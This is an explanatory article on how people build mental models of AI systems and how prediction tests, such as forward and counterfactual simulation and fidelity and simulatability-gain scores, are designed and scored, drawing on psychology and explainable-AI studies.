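# How people form a mental model of an AI system, and how prediction tests it

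## What a mental model of an AI system is and why prediction is used to test it

A mental model of an AI system is a person's working idea of how the system behaves, which they use to anticipate what it will do. A radiologist who has worked with an image classifier for a month has one, and so does anyone who has learned which requests a chatbot tends to get wrong. Even when a mental model is vague or wrong, it determines when the person relies on the system and when they check its work. Researchers want to know how people form mental models and how examples and explanations can improve them, so they need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. A common way is a prediction test, in which the researcher gives the person an input they have not seen before, asks what the AI system (the target system) will do with it, and checks the answer against what the system does.

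### Mental models in psychology and design

The idea of a mental model is older than AI. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, trace it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide action. His standard example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that predicts the tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. For Craik, a model only needs to give the same outputs as its object for the same inputs. In Johnson-Laird's own theory, a mental model must also be iconic, meaning that its structure corresponds, as far as possible, to the structure of the situation it represents. He proposes that people reason by building such models from what they hear and concluding whatever holds in all of them.

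Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, describes those models as temporary sketches in working memory. She contrasts them with the lasting knowledge that people bring to a device or a domain, which a second line of research studies. She and Albert Stevens had collected early work of this second kind in a 1983 volume, *Mental Models*. She defines a mental model as a representation that "supports understanding, reasoning, and prediction". A user's picture of an AI system belongs to the second line of research, since it builds up over weeks of use.

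People can heat their homes using a mental model that is wrong. Gentner describes work in which Kempton interviewed people about home heating and found two models of the thermostat. Some people thought it worked like a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought it worked like a threshold, with the furnace running at one rate until the house reaches the set temperature. Most household systems work the second way. Records from real homes were consistent with both models. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others changed it constantly and pushed it very high, which is expensive and follows from the valve model.

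Kempton began by asking people what they believed, but people often cannot put their knowledge into words. They also overrate it, as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out. Prediction avoids both problems. In a 1983 experiment, Gentner and Donald Gentner studied people who thought of electric current as water in a pipe and people who thought of it as a crowd moving through a hall. Batteries are easier to understand with the water model, where they act as pumps, and resistors are easier with the crowd model, where they act as gates. When the participants predicted how simple circuits would behave, the water group did better on combinations of batteries and the crowd group on combinations of resistors, so their right and wrong predictions revealed which model they were using.

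A prediction question can distinguish between two mental models only if they lead to different predictions. Under both ideas of the thermostat, the house gets warmer when someone turns the dial up, so only a question about how fast it warms will tell them apart.

Psychologists study the user's mental model, but designers also have to consider their own. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) called the designer's conception of a system the Design Model and the user's conception the User's Model. He called everything the user encounters, including knobs, displays, manuals and error messages, the System Image. The user never sees the Design Model and has to form the User's Model from the System Image alone.

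Norman had this problem with his own refrigerator. It had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, with a control labelled for each, which suggested that each control set the temperature of one compartment. In practice, the two controls interacted. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat. Without a plain explanation of which control did what, and with a 24-hour wait to see the result of each change, he found it almost impossible to operate. He thought such an explanation would have made it workable.

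### A system whose rule nobody wrote

Norman's refrigerator came with a bad explanation, but an engineer could presumably have supplied a good one. There may be no such engineer for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Its developers choose the training data, a general form for the model and a measure of error. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The developers can describe that procedure exactly, but nobody wrote down the rule that the resulting numbers amount to. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for the research agency of the US Department of Defense (DARPA), called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". That description is fair for a large neural network but too sweeping for machine learning models in general, since anyone can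 follow a short decision tree.

Reading the training data would not tell a user what rule the system learned. There may be millions of records, and even a person who read them all would know only what the system learned from. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that for complex tasks nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail, and that testing all possible inputs may be computationally or logistically infeasible. The user must therefore infer the rule from a sample of the system's behaviour, perhaps with some explanation attached. In Norman's vocabulary, the System Image of a learned system consists largely of its outputs.

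In a simplified example, a lender uses a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The classifier approves every applicant whose income is at least 40 on a scale of 0 to 100 and refuses everyone else. The loan officer who works with it sees its decisions but does not know the rule. Real lending systems weigh many facts about an applicant and seldom reduce to a single cutoff, but this example uses one so that a reader can check every prediction by hand.

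### From examples to a score

The officer first watches the classifier's decisions, then infers a rule, predicts new decisions and compares her predictions with the results. Suppose the classifier approves an applicant at 70 and refuses one at 20. Any cut-off above 20 and up to 70 fits these two cases, and she settles on 50. She then predicts the decision for each new applicant before seeing it. She correctly predicts approval for an applicant at 80, but she predicts refusal for one at 45 and the classifier approves. If she learns of the mistake, she can lower her cut-off and make her next predictions with a more accurate mental model.

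Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, put this sort of learning inside a longer chain. Instruction gives the user a first mental model, experience and explanations refine it, and the better model leads to better work with the system and to trust in the right places. They offered the chain as a hypothesis, and *Measures for explainable AI*, which prints much the same diagram, calls it deficient as a psychological model. A prediction test examines the middle link, the mental model itself. (The similar phrase "user model" means something else, as Hoffman and colleagues note: a computer's representation of the person.)

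The usual score is simple. Fidelity is the share of new inputs on which the person's prediction matches the target system's actual output. As a formula:

fidelity = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[p(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the new inputs, p(xᵢ) is the person's prediction of the system's output for xᵢ, and f(xᵢ) is the actual output. The bracketed term is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, so fidelity is the fraction of new inputs for which the person predicted the output correctly.

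Suppose ten applicants have incomes of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The classifier approves the six from 45 upwards, and the officer, with her cut-off at 50, predicts approval for the five from 55 upwards. They disagree only at 45, so her fidelity is 0.9. With the same mental model, she would have scored 0 if all ten incomes had been between 41 and 49, and 1 if all had been above 50. A fidelity score therefore means little without the inputs that produced it, and choosing them is a large part of designing a test. Fidelity is harder to score for systems that answer in free text, because someone must decide when two differently worded answers count as equal.

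The measure is particularly suited to learned systems because researchers can check predictions against what the system does. A researcher could have checked Norman's account of his refrigerator against the manufacturer's drawings. There is no agreed description of a large neural network to use in the same way, but anyone who can run the network can find out what it does with a given input. A fidelity score does not settle the harder question of whether a person who predicts well also understands the system.

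### What the system will say, and whether it will be right

Fidelity concerns what the system outputs, whether or not that output is correct, but users often want to know whether it will be correct. In the lender's case, an approval is correct if the applicant repays. Suppose an applicant at 42 gets a loan and defaults. An officer who has worked out the cut-off predicts the approval and gets full marks for fidelity, but may not have foreseen the default. A colleague who doesn't know the cut-off might still have noticed that most of the classifier's wrong approvals go to seasonal workers. The colleague knows something about the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

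These two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse because in a simple case one yields the other. If there are only two possible outputs and the person knows which is correct, predicting that the system will err also predicts its output. With three or more possible outputs, predicting an error doesn't identify which wrong answer the system will give. And a person who doesn't know the correct answer, as is usual for someone consulting an AI system for advice, cannot tell from the output whether it is correct.

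When a system is usually right, a person can also reach high fidelity just by answering each question correctly, with no particular knowledge of the system, so test designers need to control for this. Which target matters depends on the situation. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car needs to know what the car will do next, while a doctor reading a machine's diagnosis needs to know whether to believe it.

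### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Prediction tests come in two main forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the target system's output on a new input, such as whether a classifier will approve an applicant with an income of 55. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard wording of the task, people receive an explanation and an input and must simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Researchers also run the task without the explanation to see how much the explanation helps.

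In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, the person sees that a classifier refused an applicant with an income of 35, then predicts whether it would approve her if her income were 45.

The name originally referred to a different task, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim had people say what must change for the system to give some desired output, though they allowed for "related variants". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an experiment on which explanations help users predict a model, turned this into a prediction question because predictions are easier to collect in quantity than people's own edits. Both senses are still in use, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) defines the task in the original way, as finding the change.

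The two versions require different knowledge. A person asked what would get the refused applicant her loan can say "an income of 90" and be right with only a vague idea of the cut-off. They would need to know the cut-off much more precisely to name the smallest sufficient change. In the prediction version, the researcher chooses the change and so controls the difficulty. The result of raising her income from 35 to 41 is much harder to predict than the result of raising it from 35 to 90.

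With language models, the changed input may be a new question of the same type. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a model that explained why a monkey would not, on average, outlive a human, citing the human lifespan of about 80 years. Annotators disagreed about whether a reader of that explanation could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought so because the explanation indicates that the answer comes from comparing lifespans, while others thought not because it gives no lifespan for either animal. The study therefore had annotators judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and scored only the questions where it does. This makes the task better defined, but the score no longer covers every input.

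### Where the test came from

DARPA's programme on explainable AI included prediction in its list of measures before the task had its current names. Gunning presented the plan to prospective contractors in August 2016. The programme was meant to help end users who depend on a system's decisions, and it set two kinds of problem. In one, a classifier picks out items of interest from multimedia data and an analyst decides which to pursue. In the other, a simulated drone learns to fly missions and an operator decides when to use it. The plan grouped its measures of a good explanation under user satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust and, for extra credit, the user's ability to correct errors. Under "mental model" it listed "'What will it do' prediction" and an assessment of the system's strengths and weaknesses as separate items, so the two targets were already distinct, at least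 on paper. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report (Gunning, 2017), kept the list unchanged for the eleven teams then building systems.

Doshi-Velez and Kim arrived at prediction tests after objecting that machine learning researchers judged interpretability largely by a sense that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evidence: experiments with real users on real tasks, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and formal measures without people. Both simulation tests belong to the second level. They cost less than a trial with doctors or pilots, and lay people can take them. But they don't test people on the job the system is for, and Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which simplified tasks preserve what matters in the real one.

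The psychologists in the DARPA programme adopted prediction with some reservations. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) thought that asking people to predict the AI's determinations was a promising way to study mental models when combined with interviews afterwards. *Measures for explainable AI* lists prediction as one of eleven ways to draw out a mental model, alongside thinking aloud, sorting cards and drawing diagrams. It calls the method "a quick window" and recommends collecting a confidence rating and the person's reasons with each prediction. It also recommends that researchers justify their choice of test cases, and the officer's scores of 0, 0.9 and 1 suggest that they should do at least that.

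## How people infer a system's behaviour from what they see it do

The loan officer arrived at her cut-off of 50 after seeing two decisions, but she also relied heavily on assumptions she had made before seeing any. She assumed that only income matters and that the system approves everyone at or above a single cut-off. Under those assumptions, the two decisions and the unexpected approval at 45 left only cut-offs above 20 and up to 45. She could then predict that a new applicant at 60 would be approved, because every remaining cut-off approves that income, but she could not tell whether an applicant at 30 would be.

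Her assumptions happened to be true. If she had thought that occupation might matter too, she would have learned far less from the same three decisions, since the applicant at 45 might have been approved because of his job. But she had to assume something, because infinitely many rules fit any three decisions. People who watch a real AI system also start with expectations, revise them as they see outputs, and apply the revised expectations to new inputs. Experiments have found characteristic errors at each step.

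### Expectations before the first output

Many people expect an AI system to perform better than they do. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 online workers in January 2023 to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. For the AI scores, the researchers chose language models of the time that matched the human partners' accuracy on each topic.

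A third of the workers never learned the real scores, so their estimates reflect what they expected from the start. On average, they thought the AI would get 3.0 more questions right in each set of 12 than they had. Those with a human partner expected a difference of only 0.8.

These are expectations about how often a system will be right. When a question has no right answer, it is harder to predict what the system will do, and people tend to rely on what they know about themselves and others.

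### Projection and how to measure it

People project when they predict that a system will do what they themselves, or people in general, would do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied both forms of projection in an experiment with 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices that affected their pay. For example, they decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, how many to bet on a gamble, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

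They then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, had chosen on average when asked to decide for a human user. They saw the model's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice.

To measure projection onto people in general, the researchers located the average prediction relative to two other averages:

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

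Here X is the participants' average choice, Y is the AI's average choice and P is the average prediction. A score of 0 means the prediction matches the human average, and a score of 1 means it matches the AI's. Suppose people choose 60 on average, the AI chooses 90, and the average prediction is 66. The prediction is 24 away from the AI's average and 6 away from the human one, so r = 1 − 24/30 = 0.2, meaning the prediction is a fifth of the way from the human average to the AI's.

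Scores in the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Five of them show the pattern:

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 |
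| Tokens bet on a gamble, out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Number chosen when aiming for two-thirds of the average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

GPT-4o was more generous than people when giving tokens away but far less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. A general belief that machines are kinder or more selfish than people would not have predicted both results. The participants expected small differences and got the direction right in four of the five problems.

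The gamble is the exception, and it shows a weakness in the measure. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but participants predicted that it would bet more. The formula uses only distances, so a prediction on the wrong side of the human average still gets a positive score. An excellent prediction can also score near 0. If people chose 60 and the AI chose 61, a prediction of 60 would score 0 despite being off by only 1. He and colleagues had planned to drop any problem in which the human and AI averages were very close, but there were none.

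The other form, self-projection, shows up in the differences between participants. More generous participants predicted a more generous AI, even though everyone was predicting the same number. In the simplest giving problem, a person who gave 10 tokens more than someone else predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Across the nine problems, the corresponding slope ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. To test whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers from memory, the researchers included a tenth problem that appeared only in the prediction stage. People who had been generous in the other giving problems expected more generosity from the AI in this one too, while their betting choices were much less closely related to their predictions.

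In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. Self-projection was about as strong as before, but the predictions were much more accurate. In the simplest giving problem, the average prediction was off by about 4 tokens for other people, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. Projection seems to be an ordinary way to predict other people, but one that works badly on a system whose choices differ from theirs.

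Neither frequent users of generative AI nor people who paid for it predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately than other participants. This may be because people rarely learn from ordinary use how a chatbot would divide 100 tokens, and participants received no feedback during the experiment.

He and colleagues expect projection onto people in general to vary from model to model. In a few comparisons with smaller models, the predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to human choices. They expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same response. If a system adapted its choices to each user, some of that self-projection would be accurate.

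One result from the trivia study suggests the opposite. Kelly and colleagues compared statistical models of how participants estimated their partner's scores. For human partners, the best model assumed that people started from their own ability and adjusted up or down. For AI partners, a model that treated people's estimates of themselves and of the AI as independent did slightly better. The difference in tasks may explain this. People may believe that a computer stores facts they don't know, which gives them a reason to ignore their own trivia score, but that belief doesn't help them guess how much the computer would give to a stranger.

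### What one observed answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how a single output changes people's expectations. In an online survey that did not name any model, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate for the first one.

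The authors call the rule that takes people from the observed answer to the new estimate the "human generalization function". The change in belief is:

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

Here b(x) is the person's belief that the model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is that belief after the person sees the model's answer to question x′. If someone says 60 per cent before seeing that answer and 45 per cent after, Δ is −15 percentage points. These beliefs concern the error boundary, because participants judged whether the model would be right and did not have to predict its answer.

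The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions for language models, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logical puzzles. In a pilot survey, most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages and used the responses so far to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs that were likely to change people's minds. The final 18,972 examples contain many more such pairs than a random sample would.

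They also tested how well a program could predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Its score was the probability that it ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A program given only whether the observed answer was correct scored 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which used the text of the questions, reached 0.81. People's updates therefore follow a pattern, and much of it depends on which subjects they think go together.

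BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. On random pairs, the average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change people's beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to. This is reasonable when judging a person, since someone who fails at something easy will probably fail at something hard.

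In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that judging ability by how hard humans find a task is less reasonable for an AI system than for a person. They hypothesised that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. In their laboratory experiments, people projected human difficulty onto the AI in this way, which distorted their expectations. A system that gets an easy sum wrong may still solve harder problems reliably, so a user may be wrong to give up on it after that error.

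Raux set out the comparison with human performers in *Human learning about AI performance* (2023), the registration of an experiment on mathematics problems. In a second registration, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (2024), participants choose whether to give each problem to a human or an AI. His theory predicts that they will use the AI for some tasks where it is at a relative disadvantage.

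People also seem to judge the wording of an answer by human standards. A version of Dreyfuss and Raux's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. When answers were equally uninformative, those less similar to what a human reader expected reduced users' trust and engagement more. This suggests that people draw conclusions from how odd a mistake looks as well as from the mistake itself, although trust is not the same as prediction.

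### Carrying the conclusion over to other tasks

An update becomes useful or harmful when the person applies it to something new. Vafa and colleagues give an example involving Llama-2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023. The model correctly answered a question about who was playing where after the members of a football team swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a second question correctly. That question had almost the same wording but different starting positions, and the model got it wrong.

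Mistakes like this can make a better model perform worse in use. The authors give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

Now suppose that a user recognises the first model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions. It gets all of them right. After trying the second model, the same user concludes that it is good at mathematics in general and gives it 100 questions of each kind. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so its accuracy in use is 67 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the weaker model. In the authors' notation, accuracy in use is:

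Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of use that goes to question x when people have model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark gives both models the same questions, so the better model never scores lower. In use, people choose the questions, and they choose differently for different models.

The second model still produced twice as many right answers. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong ones do, and Vafa and colleagues varied how harmful a wrong answer was assumed to be when they compared eight language models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, but it came last, at 0.379, for a user who demanded 99 per cent confidence.

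The other seven models all scored between 0.381 and 0.392, so the second result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers also did not survey users of each model for this comparison, but used BERT to estimate what people would think after seeing one answer. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but the comparison is only modest evidence that this happened with these models, all of which date from 2023 or earlier.

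The trivia study followed people's expectations over a longer series of observations. Kelly and colleagues applied item response theory to the scores that participants expected. This method from educational testing treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty, so the researchers could work out how able each participant thought the partner was in each topic. They could then check whether someone who thought the partner was good at, say, geography also thought it was good at mathematics.

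Participants distinguished between topics for both AI and human partners. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even though the actual correlations were similar. This held among participants who saw the partner's real score after every set. For example, participants had overestimated the less accurate AI partners overall, so after the first round they lowered their estimates in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low.

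Participants saw the score after each of sixteen sets, which is more careful feedback than most users ever get. This feedback corrected some of the general optimism, mostly in the first four to six sets, and after that the estimates moved slowly. At the end, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher per set than equally accurate people, and their estimates for individual topics had not reached the true values.

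### When one's own judgement is a good guide

Projection works when the system behaves like a person. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found this even with pictures made to fool an image classifier. Some of these adversarial images are abstract patterns that a classifier labels as familiar objects, and others are ordinary pictures with small changes that make it give the wrong label. Researchers had often taken them as proof that machines see very differently from people.

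In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They might have been relying on something superficial, such as an orange blob having the colour of a bagel. So in the next experiment, a new group chose between AlexNet's top two labels for each pattern, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Most people still picked the top label more often than chance, and agreement with AlexNet was above chance for 71 per cent of the patterns.

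In a later variation, one group saw all 48 labels and tried to "think like a machine", and 88 per cent of its members matched AlexNet more often than chance. The researchers gave another group the same labels but simply asked what each picture was, and 90 per cent of that group matched AlexNet more often than chance. This suggests that people did not need a special theory of the classifier, because their own impressions were close enough to its labels.

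These results show less about fidelity than the percentages may suggest. A person who beats chance with 48 options can still be wrong most of the time. The tasks also didn't ask participants to predict whether the classifier would make a mistake, which users have to do with ordinary pictures. In an experiment with altered handwritten digits, for instance, participants knew that the classifier had misread each digit and only had to identify its wrong answer.

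In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each of 60 pictures as being about baseball, and revealed the classifier's answer after each prediction. The researchers had selected the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20. People who saw only the pictures predicted 12.0 answers correctly in the first block of 20, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. They recognised baseball themselves about 98 per cent of the time, so they would have scored about 14 if they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them. They scored lower because they tried to guess where it would go wrong.

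In the last two blocks, a second group also saw, below each picture, the four others most similar to it in the features the classifier used. Their score rose to 14.3 by the final block, clearly better than the first group's but barely above what they would have scored by projection. Their accuracy at recognising baseball fell from 98.9 per cent to about 93 per cent, apparently because the neighbouring pictures influenced what they saw. Even so, the improvement suggests that the choice of what to show people matters, and researchers have since selected examples specifically to counter projection.

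### How slowly beliefs change

Watching a system more does not automatically give people a better mental model of it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which an AI agent called WordBot gives one-word hints to help a human partner guess a target word. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess. Its knowledge was also uneven. For "paris", it gave the hints "city", "usa" and "plant".

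In an online study, 89 people played either 5 or 10 rounds and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. Playing twice as many rounds made no measurable difference to their answers. But people who won more often had more accurate beliefs. Those who won less often were more likely to think that WordBot remembered past games and responded to their guesses.

The study can't show whether a good mental model helps players win or whether losing leads them to form a bad one. A player who wrongly thinks that a hint responds to the last guess may well misread the hint. But a losing player also sees more hints in each round, and so has more chances to find a pattern that isn't there.

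Gero and colleagues also listened to 11 people think aloud as they played. Surprises often changed players' minds about WordBot, particularly when the game revealed the target word and a strange hint made sense. One player had assumed that WordBot gave only synonyms until it gave an antonym. But some players invented justifications for hints that were plainly bad, while others blamed WordBot for hints they had misunderstood.

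A 2007 field study, *How it Works* by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, suggests which beliefs are easiest to change. The researchers installed screens outside the offices of four managers at a university. Software used readings from each manager's computer, including typing and the sound of talking, to estimate whether the manager was free to be interrupted, and the screens showed the estimate on a scale from red to green. Over six weeks, the researchers interviewed eight members of staff, none with a background in programming or machine learning, about how they thought the system worked.

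Their beliefs about what the system could detect improved somewhat. Over the weeks, they named fewer possible sensors but about as many correct ones, roughly two each, so a larger share of their beliefs was true. Their reasons were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

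The staff's ideas about how the system turned its readings into a colour hardly changed. Some thought it followed a list of rules, while others thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closer to the truth. For half the staff, the screen also listed up to three readings that had most influenced the estimate. This made no detectable difference, and people who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next interview. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a small effect. It also relied on what people said about the system and did not test their predictions.

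One member of staff believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen showed red while the manager was free, the employee supposed that she had finished her work but not yet changed the colour. The list of readings did not correct this belief, because the employee took it as the manager's justification for her choice. Almost any colour fits this theory as long as the manager is at her desk, but a change of colour while she was out of the building would have been much harder to explain.

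## How a prediction test is built and scored

The employee who thought her manager set the colour by hand never had to predict what the screen would show. A test that asked her to do so could have exposed her mistake. Researchers building such a test have to decide what people see first, which cases to ask about and what to compare the answers with, and any of these choices can change the score.

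### The test step by step

*Evaluating Explainable AI* used two classifiers. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested 32 undergraduates in person.

The forward test had four phases. Students first studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the classifier's output but no explanation. They then put the examples away and predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, such as a list of the words that had counted most towards the output. They then predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, and the researchers compared the two rounds of predictions.

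The counterfactual test had only the two rounds of predictions. In both rounds, students saw the true answer and the classifier's output for each original input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of that output.

Some of the improvement between rounds may come from repetition. The researchers attribute all of it to the explanations, since the person, the examples and the questions stay the same. But by the second round of the forward test, students had also studied the examples twice and had already thought about each question once. A second group that went through all four phases without explanations would show how much repetition contributes.

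In another design, nobody is asked the same question twice. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) studied a system that answers questions requiring two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the businessman who co-founded a certain company?" Participants predicted whether the system's answer was right, so this was a test of the error boundary. The explanation was two simpler questions and the system's answers to them.

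To compare five combinations of information, the researchers divided 50 participants into five groups and 100 questions into five sets. In this design, called a Latin square, each group saw each set once, with a different combination each time, so every combination covered all the participants and all the questions. Accuracy was 58.2 per cent when participants saw only the question and the system's answer, and 63.5 per cent when they also saw the simpler questions and answers. The design's weakness is that participants may remember what an explanation taught them about the system when they move on to a set without explanations.

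### Four controls

*Evaluating Explainable AI* combined four controls, each of which prevents a different error.

A prediction test should use inputs other than the ones people have seen explained, because an explanation often contains the output. LIME, for example, approximates a classifier's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, and it also displays an estimate of the output. A loan officer who reads that a classifier refused an applicant because the applicant's income of 35 is below 40 can repeat that decision without a mental model, but she needs one to predict the decision for a new applicant with an income of 38. Three earlier studies explained an input and then asked people about the same one.

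The second control is a baseline without explanations. People can predict many of a system's outputs from examples and their own judgement, so a score of 70 per cent with explanations does not by itself show that the explanations helped. The students in this study averaged 63 per cent on film reviews and 71 per cent on census records before they saw any explanations.

Researchers can also balance the test items by whether the system was right. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 inputs. A user who knows nothing about the system but gives the true answer every time will match its output on 90 of them. If the researchers instead choose 50 inputs that the system gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, the same user scores 50 per cent, which is chance level when there are two classes.

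The researchers also included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in the test, so someone who always predicted "positive" would score 50 per cent too.

A balanced test is better at detecting knowledge of the system, but its score does not show how well people would predict in everyday use. Xie and colleagues' system was right on 91 per cent of the questions they had available, but on only half of those in the test. Participants who saw just the question and answer scored 58 per cent on the test. They accepted about 83 per cent of the system's right answers and, by implication, recognised only about a third of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would have been right about 79 per cent of the time on the original mix of questions, where someone who always trusted the system would have been right 91 per cent of the time.

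The fourth control is to require an answer to every question. If people may skip questions, an explanation that applies to very few inputs can look excellent. Suppose the loan officer learns only that the classifier refuses everyone with an income below 10. Of the ten applicants in the earlier example, this tells her the outcome only for the one with an income of 5. She scores 100 per cent if she answers only that question, but can expect 55 per cent if she also has to guess the other nine by tossing a coin.

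### From two scores to a gain

The simplest way to compare the two conditions is to subtract one fidelity score from the other:

simulatability gain = A(with) − A(without)

Here A(with) is fidelity with the explanation and A(without) is fidelity without it. If fidelity rises from 0.62 to 0.70, the gain is 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The same gain is harder to achieve when people already predict well. Someone who starts at 0.95 cannot gain 8 points at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

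normalized simulatability gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

In the example, this gives 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21. The explanations removed about a fifth of the errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues used language models as the predictors, but the formula works the same way for people.

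Normalizing can reverse the ranking of two explanations. An explanation that raises fidelity from 0.92 to 0.95 has a gain of 0.03 but a normalized gain of 0.38, above the 0.21 in the first example. The normalized gain also becomes unstable when initial fidelity is near the top of the scale. If people start at 0.95, a change of one percentage point in fidelity moves the normalized gain by 0.2, and a fall to 0.80 produces a normalized gain of −3. Reporting both fidelity scores alongside the normalized gain lets readers see when either problem has occurred.

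### When the explanation contains the answer

A test cannot always use different inputs from the ones that were explained. A language model usually gives its reasons together with an answer, and a researcher may want to know whether those reasons help someone predict that same answer. But the reasons may reveal the answer and leave little to predict, as when an explanation ends "so the applicant cannot afford the loan."

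Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They did not consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. They estimated that about 85 and 97 per cent of the explanations in two human-written collections gave away the answer, so discarding those would have left very little to study.

Their method first checks whether the predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results:

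LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)
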